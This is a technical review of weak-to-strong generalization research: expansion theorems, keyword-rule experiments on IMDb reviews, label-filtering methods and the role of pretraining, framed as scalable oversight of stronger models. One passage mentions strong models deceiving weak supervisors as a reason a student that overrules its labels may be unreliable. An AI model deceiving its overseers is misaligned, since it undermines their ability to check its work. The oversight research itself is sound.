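$$\mathrm{err}(f,y \mid S_i) \le \frac{\mathrm{err}(f,\tilde{y} \mid S_i) - \alpha_i(2c'-1) + 2c'\alpha_i P(\overline{R(f)} \mid S_i)}{1 - 2c'\alpha_i}, \qquad c' = \frac{c}{1-\alpha_i + c\alpha_i}$$

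This gives exactly 0 here. If the student got one of the 20 groups wrong, it would disagree with 23 labels, and the formula would give (0.23 − 0.20) / 0.60 = 0.05, which is again the student's exact error.

Expansion with $c = 1$ also holds when a rule reads only a keyword, the student reads only the rest of the review, and the two are statistically independent within each class. The wrongly labeled reviews then look to the student like a random sample of their class. Blum and Mitchell analyzed this situation in 1998 for co-training, a method in which two models learn from different parts of the same examples. Lang and colleagues show that their theorem reproduces the earlier result with $c = 1$ and $q = 0$. Real keywords depend somewhat on the rest of the text, and $c$ in effect measures how close they come to independence.

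The published version adds a result in the opposite direction. In Proposition 4.1, Lang and colleagues prove that the expansion condition fails if the student's class contains any model that matches the supervisor on every covered example. The proof uses a student that copies the supervisor perfectly. Wherever a correctly labeled example has a wrongly labeled neighbor, this student answers the two differently, so it isn't robust there. The examples where it is both right and robust therefore have no wrongly labeled neighbors, which makes $c$ zero.

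A more flexible student can therefore fit the labels more closely, which lowers the disagreement term, but it can also fit the mistakes more easily, which lowers $c$. Lang and colleagues connect this trade-off to a finding by Zhang and colleagues that the best student size differs from task to task.

Taken literally, Proposition 4.1 makes it hard to apply the theorem to large language models. A model like GPT-4 has enough parameters to memorize almost any set of labels, and Burns and colleagues expect exact imitation with unlimited training data. The theorem can still apply if $\mathcal{F}$ contains only the models that a given training procedure reaches, which is how Lang and colleagues define it in their experiment. But then the length of training and the amount of data become part of the condition, and any explanation of why correction happens has to include them.

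### Students that are robust only on average

Adversarial robustness is a strong assumption. A review is non-robust if even one odd paraphrase changes the student's answer, and such inputs often exist for neural networks. Most weak-supervision pipelines don't train for adversarial robustness, and Burns and colleagues' students improved without it. A theorem that required it would therefore leave most of the observed gains unexplained.

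Lang and colleagues replace it with a condition on the average. The probability that the student gives a random example and a random neighbor of it different answers must be at most $\gamma$. This condition can hold even if every example has some neighbor that changes the student's answer. By Markov's inequality, the share of examples where the student is not $\eta$-robust is then at most $\gamma/\eta$. If the student changes its answer on 2% of random paraphrases, for example, then at most 10% of reviews can have more than 20% of their paraphrases answered differently. The theorem keeps its form, with $R_\eta(f)$, the set of examples where the student is $\eta$-robust, in place of $R(f)$.

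The price is a stronger kind of expansion. Suppose each correctly labeled review has 100 neighbors, of which 99 have correct labels and one has a wrong label. These single links might reach every wrongly labeled review in the dataset, so ordinary expansion would be high. But a student could copy every wrong label and still change its answer on only 1% of the neighbors of any correctly labeled review. To rule this out, the neighborhood has to stay large after someone removes the most damaging small fraction of the links. Lang and colleagues define a link's weight as the product of the probabilities of the two examples it connects, $w(x,x') = P(x)P(x')$. The $\eta$-robust neighborhood size is the smallest share of $A$ that still accounts for a $1-\eta$ fraction of the link weight:

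$$P_{1-\eta}(U, A) = \min_{V} \big\{ P(V \mid A) : w(V,U) \ge (1-\eta)\, w(\mathcal{N}(U),U) \big\}$$

Robust expansion requires this quantity to exceed $c \cdot P(U \mid B)$, and is the same as ordinary expansion when $\eta = 0$. The relaxed theorem covers far more realistic students because it assumes less about them, but it requires the wrongly labeled examples to have many links to correctly labeled ones.

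### A test on film reviews

The experiment uses the IMDb film reviews, with 25,000 for training and 25,000 for testing, half of them positive. The supervisor is a rule that labels a review positive if "incredible" occurs more often than "horrible", labels it negative if "horrible" occurs more often, and otherwise abstains. It labels only 6% of the reviews, about 1,500 in each set.

The student is a linear classifier on top of SentenceBERT, a pretrained network that turns a text into a list of numbers (an embedding) so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. SentenceBERT stays fixed, and only the classifier learns from the rule's labels. Lang and colleagues trained the classifier five times, each on a random 80% of the covered training reviews, and used the rule's labels on the remaining 20% to decide when to stop, so no gold labels entered the student's training.

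To measure expansion, the experimenters treat paraphrases as neighbors and look for a paraphrase of each wrongly labeled review that the rule labels correctly. For example, one negative review, which the rule labels positive, calls watching the film "an incredible burden". A paraphrasing model first rewrites the review without either keyword, so that the film is just a burden. GPT-4 then rewrites the result to include the other keyword, and the film becomes "a horrible burden". The meaning has barely changed, but the rule now gives the right label. A separate classifier, trained on gold labels and itself wrong on 10.6% of test reviews, discards paraphrases whose sentiment seems to have flipped.

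The definition of $c$ involves the worst set in the whole collection, which is computationally intractable to find. Lang and colleagues approximate $c$ by computing the expansion for each of the five trained students and taking the smallest value. The table gives their results, which are the same in the first and published versions of the paper except for the row from Theorem 4.1, which follows from the rows above it.

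| | Negative reviews (class 0) | Positive reviews (class 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Rule's error rate, $\alpha_i$ | 0.11 | 0.33 |
| Measured expansion, $c$ | 0.848 | 0.497 |
| Student's disagreement with the rule, worst run | 0.12 | 0.29 |
| Bound from Theorem 4.1 | 0.09 | 0.37 |
| Bound from the tighter version | 0.05 | 0.37 |
| Student's true error, worst run | 0.04 | 0.35 |

For negative reviews, Theorem 4.1 gives an upper bound on the student's error rate of 0.12 + 0.11 × (1 − 1.272) ≈ 0.09. This is below the rule's error rate of 0.11, so it guarantees some correction, and the student does much better than the bound. For positive reviews, the bound is 0.29 + 0.33 × (1 − 0.7455) ≈ 0.37, which is above the rule's 0.33 and so guarantees no correction. The student's worst run was slightly worse than the rule. The two versions of the bound agree for positive reviews because the student only just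 meets the theorem's second condition: its disagreement is 0.29 and the limit is 0.2905.

Applying the accounting identity to these figures gives estimates of how many labels the student corrected and how many new errors it made. Out of 100 covered negative reviews, the rule mislabels 11. The student corrects about nine or ten of these and mislabels two or three reviews that the rule got right. Out of 100 covered positive reviews, the rule mislabels 33. The student corrects about 13 or 14 of these and mislabels 15 or 16 that the rule got right. These counts are approximate because the worst disagreement and the worst true error may come from different runs.

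Averaged over the five runs, the student was right on 69.1% of positive reviews and the rule on 67.1%, but with a standard deviation of 4.6 points the difference could easily be noise. On negative reviews the student was right on 95.5% and the rule on 89.5%. Weighted by class size, the student's accuracy on covered reviews was about 87% and the rule's about 82%, and most of the improvement came from negative reviews.

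A second measurement shows the effect of copying more directly. An older theorem, published by Wei and colleagues in 2020 for models that train on their own predictions, requires expansion in the other direction, meaning that the student's mistakes on wrongly labeled examples must have enough neighbors among the correctly labeled ones. It applies only if this expansion exceeds $\alpha_i/(1-\alpha_i)$, above which each copied mistake implies more than one new mistake on a correctly labeled example. For negative reviews, Lang and colleagues measured 0.17 against a threshold of 0.12, or about 1.4 new mistakes per copied one, so copying worsens the student's fit to the supervisor's labels. For positive reviews they measured 0.32 against a threshold of 0.49, or about 0.65 new mistakes per copied one. There the student can improve its fit by copying, and it ended up correcting little or nothing.

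### How much the test can bear

Lang and colleagues conclude that their theory can distinguish cases where correction occurs from cases where it doesn't. It did so in this experiment, which covered only two classes of one dataset, one rule built from two words, and one kind of student. Also, an upper bound above the rule's error rate means that correction isn't guaranteed, not that it won't occur, so the positive reviews are a weaker test of the theory than they look.

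The measured expansion also comes close to measuring the result itself. Leaving robustness aside, the estimate of $c$ is the student's accuracy on reworded versions of the wrongly labeled reviews, divided by its accuracy on the correctly labeled ones. Computing it requires a trained student and the true labels. If the student answers the original and the reworded review the same way, $c$ will, almost by construction, track the share of mistakes it corrected. So the close match between the bound and the true error shows that the student mostly ignores which of the two keywords a review contains. This helps explain why this student beats this rule, but it doesn't show that anyone could have predicted the gain before training.

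Lang and colleagues wanted evidence of expansion, so they left the term for non-robust reviews out of the bounds in the table. This makes the bounds too optimistic. If the student were non-robust on 10% of covered negative reviews, the bound from Theorem 4.1 would rise from 0.09 to about 0.12 and no longer guarantee any correction. The tighter bound would rise from 0.05 to about 0.07 and still guarantee some. The experiment also measures ordinary expansion, but the guarantee for a student that is robust only on average requires the stronger kind.

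The measured expansion $c$ can be too small because the paraphrasing procedure finds only one neighbor per review and may miss others. It can also be too large, since trying five students instead of all possible ones may miss the worst set. Lang and colleagues prove that the measured value won't exceed the true one by much if the sample is large compared with the VC dimension of the collection of sets, a measure of how many different ways its sets can divide the data. That guarantee doesn't help here because SentenceBERT's 768-dimensional embeddings allow a VC dimension of up to 769, and the rule mislabels only about 100 negative and 160 positive reviews in the test set.

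Two of the figures for negative reviews are inconsistent. The average accuracy of 95.5% means an average error of 4.5%, but the error reported for the worst of five runs is 4%. The two figures may come from different samples of reviews. With a standard deviation of 1.4 points, at least one run must have had an error slightly above 5%, about the same as the tighter bound. The student clearly corrected mistakes on negative reviews either way, but the bound is probably not as far above the true error as the table suggests.

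### From a keyword rule to a small model

The theorem covers both keyword rules and small language models, so the same conditions could produce correction in both settings. This is the best available support for the second premise. But the experiment measured those conditions only for a keyword rule, and keyword rules probably satisfy them unusually well.

When a keyword rule mislabels a review, changing a single word produces a review with the same meaning that the rule labels correctly. Every mistake therefore has correctly labeled paraphrases close by, and the GPT-4 step in the experiment relies on this. A small language model judges a review by more than one word, so if it misses the sarcasm in a review, it will probably miss it in most paraphrases too. Wrong labels then fill whole groups of similar reviews, and the student copies them.

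A neighborhood could also be based on a larger model's representations instead of paraphrases. Two reviews that the small model can't tell apart might look quite different to the larger model, and this neighborhood might link the small model's mistakes to examples it got right. But the theory permits any neighborhood, so a researcher who already knows that the student improved can look for one that fits, and finding one would then be weak evidence. A fair test would fix the neighborhood first and then measure expansion for a small model's labels. The weak-to-strong experiments use tasks with known answers, so the data for such a test exist. It would be informative even to count how many times each review the small model got wrong must be paraphrased before the model gets a version right.

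Expansion is only one way for a student to beat its teacher. *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Moniri and Hassani, 2025) describes the mechanisms as poorly understood and identifies three in simple mathematical models. One arises in ridge regression, which fits a linear model while penalizing large weights. If the teacher's penalty was too small, the teacher fits noise in its training data, and a student with a suitable penalty can compensate. A small model fine-tuned on a limited set of correct labels could have this flaw. A rule about the word "horrible" has no penalty or training data, so a gain of this kind in the weak-to-strong experiments would have no counterpart in programmatic weak supervision.

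The evidence for the second premise is therefore partial. Lang and colleagues show that a shared mechanism is possible and that something like it operates for one rule and one class of reviews. It is unclear whether the same mechanism produces the gains that Burns and colleagues measured, especially for reward modeling, where those gains were smallest. Lang and colleagues list extending their analysis to reward modeling as future work.

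## Performing where the supervisor gives no label

The keyword rule in the IMDb experiment labels 6% of the film reviews, so the end model's overall accuracy depends far more on its performance on the other 94% than on whether it corrects the rule's mistakes. Coverage expansion means that the student performs well on examples the supervisor left unlabeled, and most sets of rules leave some unlabeled.

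### Why reweighting cannot help

Training data often differ from the data a model will meet later, and a standard remedy is importance weighting. Each training example counts for more or less depending on how common it is in the target data:

$$w(x) = \frac{P(x \mid \text{target})}{P(x \mid \text{training})}$$

Suppose a rule labeled half of all short reviews and a tenth of all long ones, choosing at random within each group. Weighting each labeled long review five times as heavily as each labeled short one would restore the original ratio of long to short reviews.

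A keyword rule either always labels a given review or never does, so the covered set $S$ and the uncovered set $T$ have no reviews in common. With $T$ as the target, every training review gets a weight of 0, and no review in $T$ appears in training. Lang and colleagues point out that this rules out importance weighting. Collecting more data doesn't help, because every new labeled review will also contain a keyword.

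The labels alone therefore don't determine how the student behaves on $T$. Lang and colleagues point out that a classifier that only counts words can fit the rule's labels perfectly by using just the two keywords, but it then has to guess on every uncovered review. A linear classifier on SentenceBERT embeddings, trained on the same labels, does reasonably well on those reviews. A guarantee for uncovered examples has to depend on which inputs the student treats alike, so the theory again uses neighborhoods, robustness and expansion.

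### A bound for uncovered examples

Theorem 4.2 bounds the student's error on $T_i$, the uncovered examples of class $i$. It has two expansion conditions, with the same $c$ and $q$:

- The uncovered examples that the student gets wrong must have enough neighbors among the correctly labeled examples, $S_i^{good}$.
- The uncovered examples that the student gets right must have enough neighbors among the wrongly labeled examples, $S_i^{bad}$.

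Both conditions concern only examples where the student is robust. The student must also fit the supervisor's labels and be robust on most of $T_i$:

$$\mathrm{err}(f,\tilde{y} \mid S_i) + P\big(\overline{R(f)} \mid T_i\big) < c\,(1 - q - \alpha_i)$$

Its true error on the uncovered examples then satisfies

$$\mathrm{err}(f,y \mid T_i) \le \left(1 + \frac{\alpha_i}{1-2\alpha_i}\right) P\big(\overline{R(f)} \mid T_i\big) + \max\left(q,\ \frac{\mathrm{err}(f,\tilde{y} \mid S_i) - c\alpha_i}{c(1-2\alpha_i)}\right)$$

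The argument is easiest to follow for a student that is robust everywhere. Let $u$ be the share of uncovered examples it gets wrong.

1. By the first condition, the neighbors of these mistakes make up at least $cu$ of the correctly labeled examples. The student repeats its wrong answer there and so contradicts correct labels.
2. By the second condition, the neighbors of its right answers make up at least $c(1-u)$ of the wrongly labeled examples. The student repeats its right answer there and so contradicts wrong labels.
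3. Both kinds of contradiction count toward its disagreement with the supervisor, which is therefore at least $cu(1-\alpha_i) + c(1-u)\alpha_i$.

Solving for $u$ gives the fraction in the theorem. The maximum with $q$ is there because expansion promises nothing for sets smaller than $q$.

The second condition is needed because even a perfect student disagrees with a supervisor that makes mistakes. Without it, all of the disagreement could reflect errors on the uncovered examples, and the bound for a robust student becomes $\mathrm{err}(f,\tilde{y} \mid S_i)/(c(1-\alpha_i))$. In the earlier example of 20 groups of paraphrases with one wrong label in each, suppose each group also has one uncovered paraphrase and the student gets one whole group wrong. It then disagrees with 23 of the 100 labels, and the weaker bound on its uncovered error is 0.23 / 0.80, or about 0.29. Theorem 4.2 gives (0.23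 − 0.20) / 0.60 = 0.05, which is the student's actual uncovered error, since it gets one of the 20 uncovered paraphrases wrong.

Like Theorem 4.1, this theorem reproduces Blum and Mitchell's result for co-training, where $c = 1$, $q = 0$ and the student is always robust:

$$\mathrm{err}(f,y \mid T_i) \le \frac{\mathrm{err}(f,\tilde{y} \mid S_i) - \alpha_i}{1 - 2\alpha_i}$$

The same bound holds for covered examples. Co-training assumes that, within each class, the part of a review that the rule reads is independent of the rest, so covered and uncovered reviews look the same to the student. Real reviews probably violate this assumption, since people who write "horrible" tend to feel strongly about the film.

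The older theorem by Wei and colleagues assumes a label for every example, so Lang and colleagues adapt it by counting each abstention as a mistake. But the theorem requires the supervisor to be wrong on less than a third of each class, so coverage must exceed two thirds even if every label is correct. If the rule mislabels 20% of what it covers, the required coverage rises to about 83%. The AGNews rules, with 69% coverage, would qualify only if they mislabeled no more than about 3.5% of the articles they covered. Theorem 4.2 has no minimum coverage, so it can apply to a rule that labels 6% of reviews.

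### The reviews with neither keyword

To measure expansion for uncovered reviews, the experimenters used only the first step of their paraphrasing procedure, which removes the keywords and so turns a covered review into an uncovered neighbor of the original. They measured the two kinds of expansion separately and used a version of the theorem that allows them to differ. With $c_1$ for expansion to correctly labeled reviews and $c_2$ for expansion to wrongly labeled ones, the fraction becomes

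$$\frac{\mathrm{err}(f,\tilde{y} \mid S_i) - c_2\alpha_i}{c_1 - (c_1 + c_2)\alpha_i}$$

The table shows their results, except for the third row, which applies the weaker bound to their figures.

| | Negative reviews | Positive reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Expansion to correctly labeled reviews, $c_1$ | 0.16 | 0.75 |
| Expansion to wrongly labeled reviews, $c_2$ | 0.98 | 0.55 |
| Weaker bound, using $c_1$ only | 0.84 | 0.58 |
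| Reported bound, using both | 0.37 | 0.33 |
| Student's true error, worst of five runs | 0.16 | 0.29 |

In every run, the student misjudged at most 16% of the uncovered negative reviews and 29% of the uncovered positive ones. The two classes are about equally common, so it was right on at least about 77% of the uncovered reviews. The rule labels none of these reviews, and guessing would be right half the time, so coverage expansion clearly occurred.

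The bounds are also better than guessing, but the one for negative reviews is very sensitive to its inputs because it is the ratio of two small numbers, about 0.012 and 0.035. If the student had disagreed with the rule on 13% of covered negative reviews instead of 12%, the bound would have been about 0.64. The reported bounds also appear to assume a perfectly robust student, since the formula without the robustness term roughly reproduces them. For negative reviews, each percentage point of non-robustness would add about four points to the bound, and the theorem would no longer apply if non-robustness exceeded roughly two points. The student's measured error is therefore much better evidence of coverage expansion than the bound is.

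For negative reviews, $c_1$ is only 0.16. This is the student's error rate on reworded versions of correctly labeled reviews, divided by its error rate on uncovered reviews. The student misjudged less than 3% of the reworded reviews, but up to 16% of the reviews that never contained a keyword. A review that calls a film horrible is probably still harsh without that word, while many of the uncovered reviews are milder or more mixed. So even a keyword rule leaves somewhat harder examples unlabeled.

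### Supervisors that answer when they should abstain

A keyword rule abstains when a review contains none of its keywords, even if the review is easy to judge. For example, it gives no label to "Two hours of my life that I will not get back," which is clearly negative. The student receives no wrong label for this review and can judge it from similar reviews that do have labels.

Suppose a change to a large program contains a subtle flaw, such as an error that appears only when two operations happen in an unusual order. The reviewer reads the code, sees that the tests pass and approves it, so the student receives a wrong label. In the theory's terms, the film review belongs to $T$ and the code change belongs to $S^{bad}$. Theorem 4.2 doesn't cover the code change, and any improvement on it would have to come from pseudolabel correction.

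Pseudolabel correction may not be possible either, because Lang and colleagues assume that the supervisor mislabels fewer than half of the covered examples in each class. Suppose a reviewer judges 1,000 changes, of which 50 have subtle flaws, and approves all the sound changes and 40 of the flawed ones. The reviewer is right 96% of the time but mislabels 80% of the flawed changes, so neither theorem applies to the flawed class, which matters most for safety.

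The student's prospects would be better if the reviewer could recognize the 40 cases and decline to judge them. Those cases would then be unlabeled, and the student would have ten correctly labeled flawed changes to learn from. Coverage expansion would still require the 40 to have neighbors among the ten. This is easy to arrange for film reviews, since a sentence can be reworded to include "horrible" without changing its meaning. Renaming the variables in a flawed program also leaves the flaw intact, but doesn't make it easier to see. The ten flaws the reviewer caught were probably more obvious to begin with. The examples a person leaves unlabeled would be the difficult ones almost by definition, whereas difficulty has only a small effect on which examples a keyword rule leaves unlabeled.

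The small model in the standard weak-to-strong setup never abstains either, but its labels on the language tasks are probabilities, and a label of 52% "yes" gives the student little to imitate. Burns and colleagues found that these probabilities were typically well calibrated, meaning that labels with 80% confidence were right about 80% of the time. Small models therefore have some information about when they are likely to be wrong. Their calibration is little evidence of whether people have the same information when they judge work beyond their ability.

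### Training on the easy part

An appendix to the weak-to-strong paper studies easy-to-hard generalization, which is a closer counterpart to coverage expansion. Here the supervisor labels easy examples reliably but can't label hard ones. Burns and colleagues train a model only on easy examples with correct labels and test it on harder ones. This isolates the problem of missing labels, since there are no wrong labels to copy.

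Chess puzzles suit this test because the website Lichess rates each puzzle by how often people solve it, on the same Elo scale that ranks players. Burns and colleagues fine-tuned models on 50,000 puzzles rated below a cutoff, which they varied between 800 and 1300, though only 25,000 puzzles were available below 800. Fine-tuning improved the models' overall performance on the full range of test puzzles. The models often improved on puzzles rated up to 1500 or higher, well above any in their training data, but on puzzles rated 2000 or more they did about as well as before or slightly worse.

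Training on easy puzzles helped with moderately harder ones and did nothing for the hardest. The difficulty ratings are imperfect because they describe the whole sequence of moves while the models predict only the first, and because a puzzle that is hard for people may be easy for a model. Still, the average over all puzzles hid the failure on the hardest ones. People supervising a superhuman model would have the same trouble, because they could check only the answers they can judge.

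Most language tasks have no difficulty ratings, so Burns and colleagues made their own. They defined a question's difficulty as the size of the smallest model that, like every larger model, answers it correctly. They then trained models on correctly labeled questions below various difficulty cutoffs, using the same number of questions for each cutoff. Accuracy on the full test set generally rose as harder questions entered the training data, though large models trained only on easy questions often did well.

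In a third test, GPT-4 compared pairs of questions and judged which was easier, and the models trained on the easiest 30% or 50%. Generalization improved faster with model size than in the main weak-to-strong experiments. Burns and colleagues call these results preliminary and warn that the ratings could be noisy. For example, GPT-4 tended to rate longer questions as harder, though the extra context may make them easier for small models. If some of the training questions rated easy were hard, the test required less generalization than it appears to.

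Easy-to-hard generalization is a case of covariate shift, in which the inputs change but the correct answer for each input doesn't. Burns and colleagues describe their main setup as mostly a matter of noisy labels and say it is unclear whether noisy labels or covariate shift would be more relevant. If people decline to judge work that is too hard for them, the easy-to-hard tests and the results on uncovered reviews are the better guides. If they approve it anyway, the experiments with wrong labels are more relevant.

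### Learning which labels to skip

A third possibility is to let the supervisor label everything and then discard the labels that are probably wrong. The simplest way is to keep only the labels the small model is most confident about. Burns and colleagues kept the top 5% to 20% of each class, which gives the supervisor about the same coverage as a keyword rule. This helped when the weak labels were very bad, at around 60% accuracy, and stopped helping once accuracy reached 70% to 80%. Discarding labels removes errors, but it also removes most of the data and probably most of the hard examples, so the remaining labels need to be much cleaner to make up for it.

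Two more recent methods train a separate component to decide which labels to use. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Huang and Li, 2026, a different team from the one behind the theorems) bases the decision on what the student knows. The student first answers questions from ARC, a set of science questions with gold labels. A classifier built on the student then learns to predict whether the student's answer to a question will be right. During weak-to-strong training, the student uses its own answer if the classifier's estimate is above 80%, and otherwise uses the weak label. The method also blends each weak label with the labels of similar questions, keeping a 90% weight on the original.

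They tested a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model as the student on three yes-or-no question sets. The table shows PGR when the supervisor was a 1.8-billion-parameter Qwen model.

| Training method | SciQ | BoolQ | CosmosQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning on weak labels | 0.45 | 0.18 | 0.21 |
| Best competing method on each task | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.36 |
| Classifier trained alongside, but no label skipped | 0.64 | 0.33 | 0.30 |
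| Full method | 0.71 | 0.41 | 0.45 |

The full method is the best on all three datasets, though on BoolQ it beats the best competitor by only 0.06 points of accuracy. The third row is the most useful for judging whether skipping labels helps. There, the student trains the classifier but never replaces a weak label with its own answer. This version still achieves about three quarters of the improvement over plain fine-tuning on SciQ, two thirds on BoolQ and a little over a third on CosmosQA. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from the extra training on questions with gold labels. The gaps are also small in absolute terms. On SciQ, the rise from 0.45 to 0.71 corresponds to accuracy increasing from 88.1% to 90.6%.

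The classifier is also least reliable where it would matter most. One measure of its quality is how often it gives a higher score to a question the student gets right than to one the student gets wrong, where 50% is chance. After training on ARC, it scored 89% on SciQ and about 80% on BoolQ and CosmosQA, but 64% on Winogrande, a harder test of commonsense reasoning, and 48% on GSM8K, a set of math problems. The first three scores support Lang, Huang and Li's interpretation that the classifier generalizes across tasks and difficulties, but the math score is no better than chance. Even a classifier trained on GSM8K reached only 69% on it.

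This method also lets the student overrule the supervisor whenever the classifier predicts that the student is right, whereas a rule's own conditions determine when it abstains. This is useful if the student's answers are honest, but supervision exists partly to catch cases where they aren't. Lang, Huang and Li acknowledge the problem and cite work on strong models that deceive weak ones as a reason the classifier may be unreliable.

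In *Trust Functions*, Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026) train a small network to estimate the chance that each of the supervisor's answers is correct. The network's input is the supervisor's hidden state (its internal numerical representation) at the last word. They train it on a dataset with gold labels in the same format. The student then trains only on the labels with the highest estimates, so the supervisor in effect abstains on the rest. For question answering, they trained the network on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, and used it to choose labels for five other multiple-choice tests. For math, they trained it on one set of problems and used it to choose answers to another. For chess, they used separate Lichess puzzles for training and selection.

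The table shows test accuracy for the largest student in five of the experiments. All three kinds of training use the same number of examples.

| Task and supervisor (its accuracy) | Student | No training | Random weak labels | Trusted weak labels | Gold labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, OLMo2-1B (43.1) | OLMo2-13B | 73.8 | 74.7 | 80.9 | 81.2 |
| Questions, Qwen3-0.6B (52.6) | Qwen3-14B | 79.4 | 86.0 | 87.1 | 87.0 |
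| Math, Qwen3-1.7B (4.3) | Qwen3-8B | 18.9 | 26.0 | 26.6 | 27.4 |
| Chess, OLMo2-1B (28.5) | OLMo2-13B | 0.0 | 38.3 | 41.5 | 54.5 |
| Chess, Qwen3-0.6B (6.9) | Qwen3-14B | 0.0 | 38.1 | 44.1 | 39.9 |

Filtering helped in every row, but by very different amounts. With the OLMo2 models, it raised the share of the possible improvement recovered on question answering from 12% to 96%. In math, random weak labels already recovered 84%, which left little for the filter to add. These shares measure improvement over the untrained student, so they aren't comparable with PGR, which measures improvement over the supervisor. PGR would be much higher here; for example, even the untrained Qwen3-14B would have a PGR of 0.78 on question answering, because it starts out much better than its supervisor.

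In the last row, the student trained on filtered weak labels beats the one trained on gold labels. This can happen because the filter changes which puzzles the student sees as well as removing errors. When Uzunoğlu and colleagues kept the selected puzzles but replaced the supervisor's moves with gold ones, the student scored 43.6, close to the 44.1 for filtered weak labels and still above the 39.9 for gold labels on random puzzles. Most of the gain therefore came from the choice of puzzles. The filter favors puzzles with lower ratings, but random puzzles matched for rating helped only the smaller students, so ease doesn't fully explain the gain. The chess results are averages over test puzzles, and a similar average hid the failure on the hardest puzzles in the easy-to-hard tests. It would be useful to know how the filtered students do on puzzles rated above 2000.

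This kind of filter also has to abstain often. In one test, Uzunoğlu and colleagues used a small set of gold labels from the target task to choose a cutoff meant to hold the share of wrong labels below 10%. The cutoff kept 16.1% of the supervisor's labels. The network also works worse when the format changes, such as from multiple-choice questions to chess, so it needs gold labels for a task that resembles the target.

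Human supervisors pose a further problem because nobody can read a reviewer's hidden state. The closest substitute is to ask reviewers how sure they are, and Uzunoğlu and colleagues tried the equivalent on their small models. In chess, choosing the labels that the Qwen supervisor reported most confidence in gave worse results than choosing at random for four of the five students. With the OLMo2 supervisor, this method helped by less than a point. A filter for human labels would have to predict mistakes from what others can observe, such as how long the reviewer spent or how large the code change was. Training it would require examples of approvals that later turned out to be wrong, and there would be no such examples for flaws that no person can find.

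## What makes the student strong

A student can have three kinds of advantage over its supervisor:

- It can represent more functions, since a large network can compute relationships that a small one can't.
- It can use features that the supervisor can't use. A keyword rule ignores all but a few words of a review, while the end model receives the whole text.
- It can know more before it receives a single pseudolabel, because of its pretraining.

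A BERT student supervised by a keyword rule has all three advantages. The small and large models that Burns and colleagues used receive the same text and share a general architecture and pretraining dataset, so GPT-4's advantage over a GPT-2-level supervisor comes from its size and its much greater pretraining compute. If the gain depends on only one of these advantages, results for students without it are a poor guide to students that have it. The informative cases are therefore students that have one advantage but lack another.

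### A large untrained network and a small pretrained one

Suppose two students train on the labels from the rule that looks for "incredible" and "horrible". One is a very large network with random initial weights, and the other is the small classifier on top of SentenceBERT from the IMDb experiment. The large network can represent far more functions, but its random weights don't connect "horrible" with "tedious", and it has only about 1,500 labeled reviews to learn English from. It can fit the labels by detecting the two keywords or memorizing the reviews, but neither method helps with reviews that lack those keywords. The extra capacity may even hurt, because the expansion condition of Lang and colleagues fails for any class of students that contains a perfect copy of the supervisor.

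Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment close to this comparison in *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*. They used 154 checkpoints of Pythia-6.9B and 317 of OLMo-7B, all saved during pretraining. The checkpoints of each model differ only in how much pretraining they have had. The researchers had smaller models, such as Pythia-1B and OLMo-1B, judge which of two responses was more helpful or more harmless, then trained each checkpoint on those labels.

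The early checkpoints did worse than their supervisors. The first 15 Pythia checkpoints showed essentially no weak-to-strong gain, even though the student has about seven times as many parameters as Pythia-1B. The student's accuracy rose with further pretraining, passed the supervisor's, and then leveled off.

Yao and colleagues froze the network and trained only a linear layer on top of it, which put the early checkpoints at a disadvantage because they could not improve poor features. An untrained network might have done better if all its weights had been trained. They also report that a student's accuracy closely tracks the accuracy of a linear classifier trained on the same checkpoint's features (an R² of about 0.90 for Pythia on the harmlessness data, where 1 is a perfect fit). With a frozen network, such a classifier is nearly the same as the strong ceiling, so the correlation may show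 little more than that students improve when their ceilings do.

In their theory, a student without pretraining fails even when trained on correct labels. The true label depends on the input $x$ through a single direction $v_*$ in $d$ dimensions, $y = f(v_*^\top x)$, and the student has to find that direction by gradient descent. A random starting direction has a correlation of about $1/\sqrt{d}$ with the right one, or 0.01 if $d$ is 10,000. If $f$ has no overall linear or quadratic trend and the number of examples grows only in proportion to $d$, the student ends up about as far from $v_*$ as it began.

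Yao and colleagues model pretraining as a step that finds the direction along which unlabeled data vary most. If this direction is close enough to the true direction $v_*$, training on weak labels moves the student closer to $v_*$ until the supervisor's bias prevents further improvement. Their worst-case guarantee requires the student to start within 0.6 to 6.1 degrees of $v_*$, depending on $f$, but in simulations, starting up to about 50 degrees away was close enough.

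They call pretraining "the essential prerequisite" for the gain, which is too strong as a general claim. Their proof covers hard functions and limited data, and they acknowledge that other theoretical work finds gains without pretraining.

Oh, Song and Yun (2025) prove one such result in *From Linear to Nonlinear*. Their inputs resemble images cut into three patches, where two patches carry signals about the class and the third is noise. An easy signal for a class always has the same sign, while a hard signal can have either sign. A linear model adds up the evidence from all patches, so if a hard signal with one sign pushes it toward the right class, the same signal with the opposite sign pushes it away. As a result, no linear model does better than chance on inputs that contain only hard signals. The units of a ReLU network pass on positive values and output zero for negative ones, so the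 network can use a different unit for each sign of a hard signal and classify every input correctly.

The ReLU network starts from random weights and trains on the linear model's labels. With plenty of data, it gets close to zero test error early on, while it still disagrees with a good share of those labels. If training continues until it matches all of them, its test error rises to roughly the linear model's level. Oh and colleagues also describe work by Medvedev and colleagues in which the student's only advantage over its supervisor is having more random features.

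| Supervisor and student | Student can represent more functions | Student can use features the supervisor can't | Student knows more from pretraining | Gain over the supervisor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword rules and BERT | Yes | Yes | Yes | Usually |
| GPT-2-level model and GPT-4 | Yes | Same text, but probably better features inside the model | Yes | Usually |
| Pythia-1B and an early checkpoint of Pythia-6.9B | Yes | No sign of it | No | No |
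| Pythia-1B and a late checkpoint of Pythia-6.9B | Yes | Same text, but probably better features inside the model | Yes | Yes |
| Linear model and untrained ReLU network | Yes | Yes, because it can represent more functions | No | Yes, if training stops in time |

A richer class of functions can therefore be enough when that is all the supervisor lacks. Language tasks are probably closer to the Pythia case, since a few thousand labels are far too few to learn a language from.

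### Learning a hard pattern under easy labels

Oh and colleagues' result requires that enough inputs contain both an easy and a hard pattern. They connect this condition to *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Through the Data-Centric Lens* (Shin, Cooper and Sala, 2024), which explains the gain in terms of the features each model can use. An easy pattern is one that both models can use, and a hard pattern is one that only the student can use.

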